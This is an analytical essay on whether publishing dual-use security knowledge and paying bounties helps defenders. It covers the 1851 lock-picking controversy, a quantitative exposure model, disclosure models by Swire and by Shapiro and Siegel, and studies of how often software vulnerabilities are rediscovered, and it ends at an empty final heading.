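# Would They Have Found It Anyway? The Counterfactual Case for Publishing Dual-Use Knowledge and Paying People to Find Misuse

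## The argument that wrongdoers already know

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can be used for good ends, such as protection, and also for deliberate harm. A description of a lock's weakness, for example, helps an owner choose a better lock and a burglar open the present one. People who publish such knowledge, or who pay others to look for it, often argue that capable wrongdoers would find it anyway, so openness mainly lets well-intentioned people find it sooner. The argument is much older than computing, and a well-known early statement of it came out of a quarrel between locksmiths in London in 1851.

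### The lock controversy of 1851

For decades the firm of Bramah kept a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window, with a notice offering two hundred guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that would open it. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American representing the New York lockmakers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition, took up the offer. On 22 July 1851 he had already opened a lock by Chubb, the other famous London maker, on a strong-room door in Westminster, in twenty-five minutes and in front of eleven witnesses. Two days later he started on the Bramah padlock, under three arbitrators who allowed him thirty days. According to the arbitrators' report, reprinted in Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Hobbs worked on sixteen days, spent fifty-one hours in the room with the lock, and won the prize by a unanimous decision. Bramah paid under protest, complaining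 that nobody had watched Hobbs work and that he had enjoyed conditions no burglar could hope for.

George Dodd compiled the treatise, published in 1853, largely from material that Hobbs supplied, and Hobbs corrected the proofs. By then some people were asking whether open discussion of bad locks taught dishonesty. Hobbs and Dodd called the worry a fallacy, writing that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than locksmiths could teach them. They argued that the dishonest would be the first to apply any new knowledge, so fairness required that honest people have it too. Hobbs and Dodd also pointed out that when someone exposed how dealers adulterated London milk, timid readers feared that the exposure would instruct the milkmen. They called this "a vain fear", because the milkmen already knew the methods and the exposure only taught purchasers to be careful.

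This argument was not new in 1853. Hobbs and Dodd quote the French naturalist Réaumur, who had asked in the previous century whether his chapter on opening locks would teach thieves how to do it, and had answered that thieves were better at it than he was.

The comparison with milk makes the case look stronger than it is. Milkmen handle milk every day, so the people in a position to cheat are more or less the people who already know how. But anyone might be tempted to break into a strong room, including many people who have never seen the inside of a lock.

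Computer security researchers later adopted the passage. In 2003, locksmiths objected to Blaze's paper on a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He reprinted the 1853 text in his reply, *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, and set it beside a 1953 safe-opening manual whose authors advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, sided with Blaze, writing that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century while the customers who bought these systems had no idea. He also acknowledged that SQL Slammer, a computer worm that had spread shortly before, might never have been written without public information about the flaw it exploited. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, described the dispute as a clash of two clichés, the programmer's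 "no security through obscurity" and the soldier's "loose lips sink ships".

The argument has since spread further. Schneier also applies the phrase "dual use", familiar from debates about dangerous biology papers, to the publication of software flaws. In AI, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the argument in the case for releasing Grover, a model that researchers built to generate fake news so that others could study defences. The reasoning was that malicious actors would find it easy to build their own anyway.

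### Four claims in one

"Wrongdoers already know" sounds like a single observation about criminals. To get from there to the conclusion that publishing makes people safer, someone has to assert four things:

1. Capable attackers would get the knowledge anyway.
2. They would use it.
3. Defenders would otherwise learn it later.
4. Defenders can act on it once they have it.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the situation described in the opening claim, where a party would get the knowledge even without a given publication. The term applies to defenders as well as attackers. A party can get the knowledge through rediscovery, by independently finding what someone else has already found. Attackers can also learn from one another or from another publication.

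The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If attackers would not otherwise have got the knowledge, publication gives it to them, and the benefit to defenders has to outweigh a harm that the publisher has caused. There may still be a case for publishing, for instance because a repair will reach every user before any attacker understands the paper, but that case depends on the speed of repair rather than on what wrongdoers already know.

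Publishing what attackers already know does not always help defenders. If attackers don't use the knowledge because they have a quicker method, such as a crowbar, warning defenders prevents no harm. If defenders already know, publication tells them nothing new. If they can do nothing about the problem, publication doesn't help them, and it gives attackers any details they had missed. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give the adversary the advantage until there is one.

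Of the four claims, only the claim that attackers would have got the knowledge anyway concerns the harm of publishing. At its strongest, it shows that publishing does no harm. The benefit depends on the other three. People who defend publication tend to concentrate on the harm, perhaps because "they know it already" is a satisfying reply. Even when true, that reply is an incomplete defence, especially for anyone who funds the search for misuse, because a lack of harm is not enough reason to pay for something.

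Each claim also involves a question of degree. "Anyway" could mean next week or in thirty years. "Wrongdoers" could mean anyone from a master safe-breaker to a bored teenager. In the master-key case, "defenders" could mean the locksmiths or their customers. If Schneier is right, the locksmiths had known of the weakness for a century and had kept selling the systems, so publication gave earlier warning to their customers, not to them. If publication helped, it did so by reaching buyers who could refuse the product or press for one of the designs that resist the attack.

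### How the claims fared with locks

Enough records of the 1851 affair survive to check the treatise against events, and they support its claims about defenders better than those about thieves.

Hobbs and Dodd assert that rogues knew how to pick the best locks, but the people they document doing so were tradesmen, not burglars. They quote an account, then about twenty years old, of a man who had advertised that he would open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. One of Bramah's workmen devised a remedy within days or weeks. The account's author thought the remedy complete, but Hobbs got past it in 1851. In America, the lockmaker Newell worked out the same general approach in the 1840s and used it to open a rival's lock and then his own. If he had not read the English account, this is a clear instance of rediscovery. A writer in *Fraser's Magazine*, whom Hobbs and Dodd quote at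 length, pointed out in 1852 that the *Encyclopædia Britannica' had explained the method nearly twenty years before. He thought that very few people had noticed, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", and that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England with the necessary tools and dexterity.

Much later, Bostrom (2011) gave this complaint a name in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a well-prepared person could work out alone. An attention hazard arises from pointing people to something that was already available. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods, so publicity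 about an especially good one shortens the search. This weakens the milk parallel, because publicity can do damage even when the facts are already in print. It is also a reason against secrecy, since Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often make it look valuable.

Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that a "hazard" is a risk of harm, which may never come about, and that hazardous information can still be worth sharing on balance. Calling Hobbs's method an information hazard therefore does not settle whether he should have published it.

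In July 1851 *The Times* feared that thieves would take up Hobbs's methods. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), which draws on the Chubb company's archive, found that some journalists deliberately left those methods out of their reports. Thieves seem not to have copied him. George Price, a Wolverhampton safe-maker, made numerous enquiries in the 1850s and could not find a single thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later he reviewed thirty-six recent safe-breakings and attributed two to lock-picking. Price was in the trade, and a neatly picked lock may leave little for anyone to report, so his counts are uncertain. They still suggest that Hobbs and his critics were both wrong to imagine burglars eager to pick locks, since burglars had easier ways in. The thieves in the great railway bullion robbery of 1855, for example, got through Chubb locks with copied keys.

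The argument that disclosure helps defenders held up better, because the lockmakers learned something sooner than they otherwise would have and acted on it. After losing the prize money, the Bramah firm took the padlock apart for the first time in many years and found it inferior in three respects to the locks it was then making. By May 1853 the firm reported that it had corrected the defects. Chubb brought out three improved locks. Patent applications for locks jumped, although a new patent law in 1852 also encouraged them.

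It is unclear whether the contests made anyone's property safer. Churchill argues that they kept the industry preoccupied with locks while it neglected the safes around them. In 1865 burglars in the City of London ignored the lock on a jeweller's safe and forced the door. The lock trade prospered. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) reports that sales at Bramah and Chubb did not suffer, and Churchill found that Chubb's revenue roughly doubled over the 1850s, helped by a good economy and by customers who now thought their old locks obsolete. Hobbs may well have been sincere about the public benefit of exposing bad locks, but he also sold new ones through the successful firm he set up in London.

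### Searching, telling the fixer, telling everyone

Hobbs searched for a weakness, showed the result to the maker and the arbitrators, and then helped to publish it in a book that anyone could buy. Arguments about "disclosure" often fail to distinguish these three acts. CERT/CC describes the handling of a software flaw similarly. Someone finds the flaw, then keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

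The argument that wrongdoers already know applies differently to publishing knowledge and to searching for it. A search can produce knowledge that nobody had before, and the finder may lose control of it even without intending to share it. The question for a search is therefore whether anyone else would have looked for that knowledge and found it.

A private report to the people who can fix a flaw gives attackers nothing unless it leaks. It can be worth making even if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, provided the recipients are willing to act. In coordinated disclosure, those who can fix a flaw hear about it first and the public hears later. In between, the parties usually observe an embargo, an agreed period in which they keep the flaw private while someone prepares a fix. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement that should last from a few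 days to a few months, have a definite end, and not be used to postpone publication indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure is now close to official policy. Sivesind (2026), in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports that agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan jointly advised suppliers in July 2026 to work with outside researchers in this way, and to avoid both silent fixes and blanket gag orders.

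A footnote in the 1853 treatise is a small precedent for this. E. B. Denison, who invented one of the new locks, knew how a very dexterous thief might defeat it. He offered to explain the countermeasure privately to manufacturers, and the book omits the method "for obvious reasons". Although Hobbs and Dodd praised publicity, they printed the footnote without comment.

Only public disclosure depends on all four claims. It may also be the only approach that works when the people who could fix a problem have known about it for a century and done nothing. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes standing disagreements over when to release a report, how much detail to include and who should receive it. People who fully agree about what criminals know can still disagree on all three.

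A bounty is a reward offered to outsiders for finding and reporting a flaw or a way to misuse something. Modern bounty schemes pay for the report, whereas Bramah's notice offered two hundred guineas for an instrument that would open the lock and did not ask for an explanation. The firm later complained that it had lost the chance of "some good scientific results" because nobody had seen the instruments in use. It still could not open its own lock from what Hobbs had told it, so it offered another two hundred guineas to watch the lock being opened. An unclaimed prize also does not prove that a lock is secure. In the autumn of 1851, a London locksmith named Garbutt tried for thirty days to open a Day & Newell lock for a £200 prize, with a similar lock to study, and failed. According to Linda Hall Library, the American locksmith Linus Yale picked that type of lock soon afterwards.

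A bounty for finding possible misuse differs from a reward for reporting misuse that has already happened. If Bramah had offered its guineas for news of a burglary through one of its locks, any honest claimant would have described a method that at least one thief had used, so nobody would have had to guess whether wrongdoers knew it. A bounty for finding possible misuse pays someone to look for a method that perhaps no thief has. From here on, "bounty" has only that meaning.

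## How to calculate what a publication changes

The argument that wrongdoers would find it anyway depends largely on how long attackers would have taken and how much sooner defenders can act. Both can be measured in attacker-years. For a flaw that no attacker has yet found, we add up the time each attacker will be able to use it before defenders close it. One attacker who can use the flaw for a year counts as much as four who can each use it for three months.

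If the finder says nothing, each attacker has to find the flaw independently. Let L be the rate, per year, at which an attacker does so. At L = 1 the search takes a year on average, and at L = 0.01 it takes a century. Let T be the number of years before defenders, working without the publication, close the flaw. An attacker who finds it after x years can use it for the remaining T − x, and one who has not found it by then gets nothing. Averaging over every possible date of discovery gives the expected time of use:

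T − (1 − e^(−LT))/L

The part after the first minus sign is the time the attacker can expect to spend searching before finding the flaw or running out of time. If L is very large, the attacker finds the flaw almost immediately and can use it for nearly all of T. If L is very small, the expected time of use is roughly LT²/2, so halving T, the time defenders take, cuts the expected time of use to about a quarter.

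Suppose the finder publishes at once and defenders close the flaw after F years. Nobody needs to search any more, so every attacker able to use the publication can exploit the flaw for F years. Publishing saves defenders T − F years, but it also saves attackers their search. It reduces the exposure to a given attacker only if it saves defenders more time than it saves that attacker.

### A worked example

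The numbers in this example are invented. Five skilled attackers each search at L = 1, and a hundred unskilled attackers each search at L = 0.01. Defenders on their own take three years to close the flaw (T = 3). If someone publishes it, they take three months (F = 0.25). The finder could also report it privately to people who can fix it in the same three months, while attackers keep searching without help.

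| Choice | 5 skilled attackers | 100 unskilled attackers | Total attacker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10.2 | 4.5 | 14.7 |
| Immediate publication | 1.25 | 25 | 26.25 |
| Private report | 0.144 | 0.031 | 0.175 |

The argument for publishing holds for the skilled attackers. Each has a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw within three years, and publication cuts their combined use of it by 88 per cent. Only about three of the hundred unskilled attackers would have found the flaw in that time, but publication lets all hundred use it for three months.

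Publication is worse than silence if an attacker-year does the same harm whoever the attacker is. It is better only if each skilled attacker does more than about 2.3 times the harm of an unskilled one. That could easily be true where the skilled attackers are organised criminals and the rest are bored teenagers, but it needs its own evidence. Even if all five skilled attackers already know about the flaw, silence results in about 19.5 attacker-years, which is still fewer than publication does. Publication is then better only if a skilled attacker does more than about 1.5 times the harm of an unskilled one.

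A faster repair would also reverse it. At equal harm, publication beats silence if defenders can close the flaw everywhere within about 51 days.

The private report, at about 0.18 attacker-years, does far better than the other two options, because defenders gain as much time as they would from publication and attackers still have to search. Anyone who uses this kind of calculation to defend publication has to explain why a private report would not be enough.

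### When no fix exists

Suppose instead that the flaw can't be fixed and disappears only when owners retire the vulnerable system at the end of the third year. F is then 3, the same as T. Publication gives the skilled attackers 15 attacker-years instead of 10.2, and the unskilled ones 300 instead of 4.5. Both groups get more attacker-years, so publication is worse regardless of which group does more harm.

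Publication gives defenders no extra time here, but it saves each attacker the whole search, which is about 0.95 years for a skilled attacker and 2.96 for an unskilled one. It would be harmless only if every attacker who could use the flaw already knew about it. Owners might still protect themselves by giving up the system early, as buyers of master-key locks could, but that is a remedy, so F is less than 3 for those who take it.

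### Which way the assumptions lean

The software security paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* chooses assumptions that favour "yes" where it can and points out those that favour "no". The exposure formula needs similar treatment, because some of its assumptions favour publication and others favour silence.

If the rate of discovery is constant, an attacker who has searched in vain for two years is as likely to succeed in the next month as in the first. In practice, the rate may change as attackers get better tools or lose interest. If L rises after it is measured, the formula understates the exposure under silence and so is biased against publication, while a fall in L biases it towards publication.

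Averaging can mislead more. The 105 attackers in the example have a mean rate of about 0.057 a year. Giving all of them that rate raises the total under silence from 14.7 to 25.5, almost the same as under publication, because the five experts pull up the mean. Using a single rate for all attackers therefore biases the result towards publishing. Measured rediscovery rates can cause the same problem, since they usually describe expert searchers.

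The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn from one another. If they share or sell what they find, the formula understates the harm of silence, which biases it against publication. The size of the bias depends on whom they tell. If the first skilled finder immediately tells the other four and nobody else, silence leads to about 18.5 attacker-years, still fewer than publication. If the first finder of any kind tells everyone, silence leads to nearly 300, and publication is clearly better. On the other hand, an attack may alert defenders, who then close the flaw before T. The formula leaves this out, which makes silence look worse than it is.

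The formula exaggerates the harm of publishing because it assumes that all attackers have the same absorption capacity, which is the ability to understand published knowledge and put it to use. If some of the unskilled attackers could never use the flaw, however they learned of it, publishing is the better choice as long as no more than 43 of the hundred can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication without code or practical tools is harder for less capable attackers to apply, though also harder for less capable defenders. Still, some attackers do use what they read. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical comparison of software flaws, found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, and that the risk of a first attack was higher.

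Assuming that a fix reaches everyone strongly favours publication. If a tenth of systems stay open until the end of the third year, and each attacker-year is counted in proportion to the share of systems still open, publication results in about 55 attacker-years instead of 26.25. The private report loses much of its advantage if the fix itself reveals the flaw. *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) cites research showing that this can happen. If all 105 attackers learn of the flaw on the day the fix appears, the private report results in about 29 attacker-years instead of 0.18.

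The formula also spreads harm evenly over time. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, 29 per cent of three years' exploits come in the first three months, compared with 8 per cent if they were spread evenly. A fix that arrives after three months would then prevent less harm than the example suggests, although patching may have caused some of the later slowing.

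Finally, the formula covers only one flaw, and most systems have several. Härtig and colleagues modelled a program in which attackers succeed by finding any one flaw while defenders have to find them all. Each extra searcher helps less than the one before. If each has a chance p of finding a given flaw, then d independent searchers have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^d. With p at 0.1, ten searchers find it 65 per cent of the time and twenty 88 per cent. Härtig and colleagues concluded that even an arbitrarily large group of defenders has an upper limit on its chance of winning. Publication may therefore recruit many more searchers without reducing T in proportion.

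### Swire's model

Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, wanted to know when the programmers' slogan about obscurity was right and when the soldiers' slogan about loose lips was. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his 2004 article sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. A disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a vulnerability they would otherwise have missed, and defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. If it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, the programmers are right, and Swire calls this the open-source paradigm. In the military paradigm, disclosure helps attackers and does little for defenders. Swire calls the category where both effects are large information sharing, and the one where both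 are small the public domain.

The model rates each effect as high or low, without numbers. Its most useful part is its account of when attackers will learn a secret without being told. The main example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, is a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it will not catch one who has seen it before or whose friends have radioed a warning. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, and Swire argues that it weakens with repeated attempts, learning from each attempt, and communication among attackers.

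Mass-market software suffers from all three. Suppose a designer booby-traps eleven of the twelve ways into a program, so that a wrong guess freezes it for good. An attacker with only one copy takes a serious risk by guessing. An attacker with many copies can lose a few, find the safe way in, and tell everyone else. A hidden surveillance camera is different, because burglars can walk past it many times without learning that it is there. In the exposure formula, easy repeated attempts mean a high L, and attackers who communicate are no longer independent.

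Swire posted the 2004 paper to a security mailing list, where it met some resistance. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to its software example because an attacker with one copy of a program can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that attackers sometimes cannot do this, for instance when the software runs on somebody else's machine, and Aitel answered him in *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004). If Aitel is right about ordinary software, the case for secrecy there is even weaker than Swire thought. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, points out that cryptographers do rely on secrets, but choose ones that are easy to vary, such as numeric keys, rather than keeping a whole design secret. The military often has no such choice, since a troopship's route has to stay secret.

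Swire also noted that the phrase "attackers already know" can assume a lot, and compared it to the strong form of the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all existing information, public or private. In the exposure formula, this means L is infinite for every attacker. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that this overstates the claim. Attackers need only enough of the relevant information, not all of it, and it is hard to know how well the underground market supplies them. Swire agreed that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only part of it. The uncertainty about the underground market matters a great deal, because in the worked example silence leads to anywhere from 15 to 300 attacker-years of exposure, depending on how freely attackers share.

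Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to put a defence in place. An army knows who its members are and can give them orders, but a software company with millions of customers can't tell only the honest ones about a repair. This is a good reason to publish. However, users who can't be ordered to install a fix may be slow to install it, so F may be long in the cases where publication is the only way to reach them.

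### Shapiro and Siegel's models

In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They modelled general information, which either side could analyse to discover unknown weaknesses, separately from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about.

In the model for general information, the government decides how much to release, and then the government and the terrorists both search a finite set of targets. More information speeds up both searches. The terrorists can attack the best target they have found so far or keep looking for a better one. Waiting uses up their resources and gives the government time to find and defend the same targets, so eventually they stop and attack. Whether release helps depends mainly on which side searches better. If the government is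 much faster, the terrorists gain little by searching, so they attack early and seldom hit anything of high value. If the terrorists are much better at searching, any release is harmful.

Shapiro and Siegel think the government usually has the advantage, because so many outside analysts can work on its side. Wein and Baveja, for example, used published performance figures for fingerprint readers to find a weakness in the American system for screening visitors. They also found a remedy that would work even against terrorists who knew how the system operated.

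Releasing information about a specific target makes terrorists more likely to know about the site, but it usually makes an attack there less likely to succeed. Release helps if it lowers the product of these two probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that release makes the terrorists certain to know of a site and cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. If the probability that they already knew was 0.8, the product falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and release helps. If it was 0.1, the product rises from 0.05 to 0.3 and release does harm. The break-even probability is 0.6. Shapiro and Siegel derive similar thresholds for many sites at once, where the government also has to consider that protecting one site may send attackers to another. They find that the case for release gets stronger as the government has more to spend on defence, provided that the information helps it spend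 more efficiently.

As a rough test of what terrorists already know, they suggest asking whether a casual observer could see the weakness or a directed internet search would find it. They contrast hazardous cargo on a public railway line, which anyone can see, with a gap in airport screening that would take substantial research to discover. An internet search cannot show whether anyone has noticed the information it finds, so the test gives too little weight to attention hazards.

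They doubt that private sharing can replace openness. When the information is general, officials often don't know which experts to ask or what those experts need. When it concerns a specific target, they can go straight to the owner, but the owner may not want to pay. When American regulators revised the threat that nuclear power plants had to be able to resist, they left out some weapons that intelligence assessments had included, because the industry considered defence against them too expensive. In the exposure formula, a private report to such an owner doesn't reduce T to three months and may not reduce it at all.

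Swire agrees with Shapiro and Siegel that disclosure helps when attackers probably know already and defenders can use the information well. They differ on how attackers learn. In Swire's model, attackers learn by trying repeatedly, so secrecy about mass-market software fails quickly. In Shapiro and Siegel's, terrorists search and then attack, and a secret can last if the weakness is hard to see. Shapiro and Siegel treat the terrorists as a single player, and Swire uses one effect for attackers as a whole. Neither model therefore separates five experts from a hundred beginners, although in the worked example the beginners account for nearly all the harm of publishing.

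Shapiro and Siegel also assume a government that wants what is best for society, but their own survey of 186 American homeland security officials gives some reason to doubt this. Just over half thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone then attacked, and 40 per cent gave that possibility a lot of weight. Officials who fear blame will tend to withhold too much. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire added commercial advantage to the reasons a software maker might have for secrecy or openness. A company may therefore publish or keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with how many attackers could use the flaw.

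## How often others find the same flaw

In the exposure formula, L is the rate at which an attacker finds a flaw without help. Attackers seldom announce what they find, so researchers estimate this rate from other people's discoveries, and for years they had little data even on those. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who said in 2017 that the debate often relied on assertions and anecdotes.

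The main attempts to measure how often others find the same flaw appeared between 2004 and 2023. They cover searches made with the tools of those years, so they give a baseline but don't predict that rate for 2026, when many people search with the same AI tools.

### Does searching use flaws up?

Eric Rescorla estimated the chance of rediscovery indirectly in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004). He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so every flaw left in a program is equally likely to be found next. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw then can't exceed the share of the program's flaws that anyone ever finds. If people find 50 flaws, that chance is at most 50 per cent in a program with 100 flaws and half of one per cent in a program with 10,000. Nobody can count the flaws that remain, but if searching were using them up, the rate of discovery should fall.

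Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a public American database, where he could date 1,391 flaws. He found no significant decline in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. He could not rule out that there was no decline at all, which would mean that rediscovery is extremely rare.

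He also worked out how likely rediscovery must be before disclosure does any good. Suppose the finder discloses a flaw along with a fix. Attackers will still hit people who have not installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and an attacker rediscovers the flaw, there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

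p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to exceed 80 per cent if the secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, but only 20 per cent if they do four times as much.

Even if an attacker would eventually find every flaw, delay has value because people generally prefer harm later to harm now. Rescorla discounted future harm at 3 to 12 per cent a year. At the lowest rate, his fitted curve implies that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12 per cent more damage than disclosure by a well-meaning finder. At the highest rate, the threshold is 52 per cent.

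Ozment disputed the finding that searching hardly reduces the supply of flaws in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose full history of code changes is public, so he could date when each flaw was written and when it was repaired. Searchers found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over thirty months. Ozment fitted ten statistical models to the monthly counts. Two matched the data acceptably, and they implied that only about four or about eleven flaws remained. He conceded that models without any depletion might fit too. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and still found a decline, though it began later and was slower. Ozment chose OpenBSD partly because its developers were unusually keen on hunting for flaws, so in most other software the supply of flaws probably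 shrinks less.

### Counting duplicate reports

Ozment also found more direct evidence in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft announced 288 flaws in these bulletins and named a reporter for 182 of them. By checking published accounts and writing to the reporters, Ozment confirmed that 14 of the 182, or 7.69 per cent, each had two or three independent reporters. Fourteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that rediscovery is not negligible.

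They also cast doubt on the assumption that flaws are found in random order. Ozment pointed out that searchers often use the same tools and concentrate on the same small, security-critical part of a program. When somebody publicises a new kind of flaw or a new place to look, others start looking too. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images.

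Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicates on a much larger scale. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently before the fix became public. In the revised edition of October 2017, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL.

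The July 2017 edition had put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. For Chrome, it had counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system generated and repeat reports of the same flaw by the same person.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. In stable releases, which ordinary people use, 8.6 per cent of Chromium's flaws and 9.3 per cent of Firefox's were rediscovered. In development releases, which mostly testers use, the figures were 4.3 and 12.4 per cent.

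Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases are harder to find than flaws in development releases. In Chromium, flaws in development releases were reported again less often, but developers fixed them in 12 days on average, against 81 days for flaws in stable releases, so there was much less time to report them again. Assuming rediscoveries were spread evenly over those periods, the rate was about three times as high in development releases, even though less than a sixth as many outside hunters reported flaws there. In Firefox the two rates were about equal, again with fewer hunters on the development side. We would expect flaws in stable releases to be harder to find if earlier searching had removed the easy ones, and this is better evidence of depletion than Rescorla had against it.

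### A private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the American research organisation RAND, analysed a rarer source, the records of a private group they call BUSBY. The group looked for "zero-days", which are flaws with no publicly available fix, and built exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the results soon became part of the argument over whether governments should keep flaws secret.

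About 40 per cent of the exploits had become public by the end of the fourteen years. BUSBY itself had disclosed about a tenth of those, and outsiders had found the rest. Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share that becomes public over shorter periods, assuming that an owner regularly discards any exploits that have become public. The median share of the remaining stock that became public before the next clear-out was 5.76 per cent with yearly clear-outs and 0.87 per cent with clear-outs every 90 days.

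They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders find and publish the flaw it uses. A quarter last less than about 1.5 years, and a quarter more than 9.5.

The yearly rate of 5.76 per cent is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life by assuming that an exploit runs the same risk every year. On that assumption, about 13 per cent of exploits would become public in the first year, so the same records also support a yearly chance of rediscovery more than twice as high. Part of the reason is that the yearly rate is a median across many years and includes exploits whose fate was uncertain, or which stopped working because programmers had rewritten the code. The average life is based on only 127 exploits, all of them either still secret or discovered by outsiders.

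| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a named reporter, 2002–2004 | Independent reports before the fix | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 private exploits, 2002–2016 | The flaw becomes public | 5.8% in a year, about 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 flaws in four open-source projects, 2009–2017 | Reports from two parties before the fix | 12.7% |
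| Atefi and colleagues | Stable releases of Chromium and Firefox, 2008–2022 | Reports from two hunters | 8.6% and 9.3% |

### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from method. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner estimated the rediscovery rate in Chrome at 4.6 per cent. Herr and colleagues estimated it at 10.8 per cent, and Atefi and colleagues estimated 8.6 per cent for the stable releases of nearly the same software. The studies covered different years and severities, and defined duplicates differently.

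The time window matters more. Duplicate counts cover only the period between the first report and the fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. The rates are not yearly, though people often quote them as if they were. An OpenSSL contributor told Herr and colleagues that this window can be as short as seven days in open-source projects, which may help explain OpenSSL's low figure.

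Scaling the rates up to a full year would also be wrong, because more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in both Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. L therefore seems to start high and then fall. A flaw that has gone several months without a second report is probably one of the harder ones to find, and the chance that someone else will find it soon is lower than average.

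Private groups may also find different flaws from the people who report to software makers. BUSBY, for example, wanted flaws it could turn into reliable exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups may also use different techniques, since reading code by hand often turns up different flaws from automatic testing. The rate of rediscovery also seems to vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty schemes, told Herr and colleagues that hunters rediscovered 16.9 per cent of flaws in its most severe tier and 28.1 per cent in the next.

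Some duplicates are never recorded. In 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so one of the best-known rediscoveries in computer security is missing from the data. Other errors make the rates too high. Hunters sometimes report one flaw under several names to collect more money, and some finders counted as independent chose where to look by noticing where a well-known researcher was looking. Herr and colleagues still think their rates are probably too low overall, because the reporting periods are short, some duplicates go unrecorded, and some finders, including criminals, have little interest in reporting a flaw.

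### What none of the studies observed

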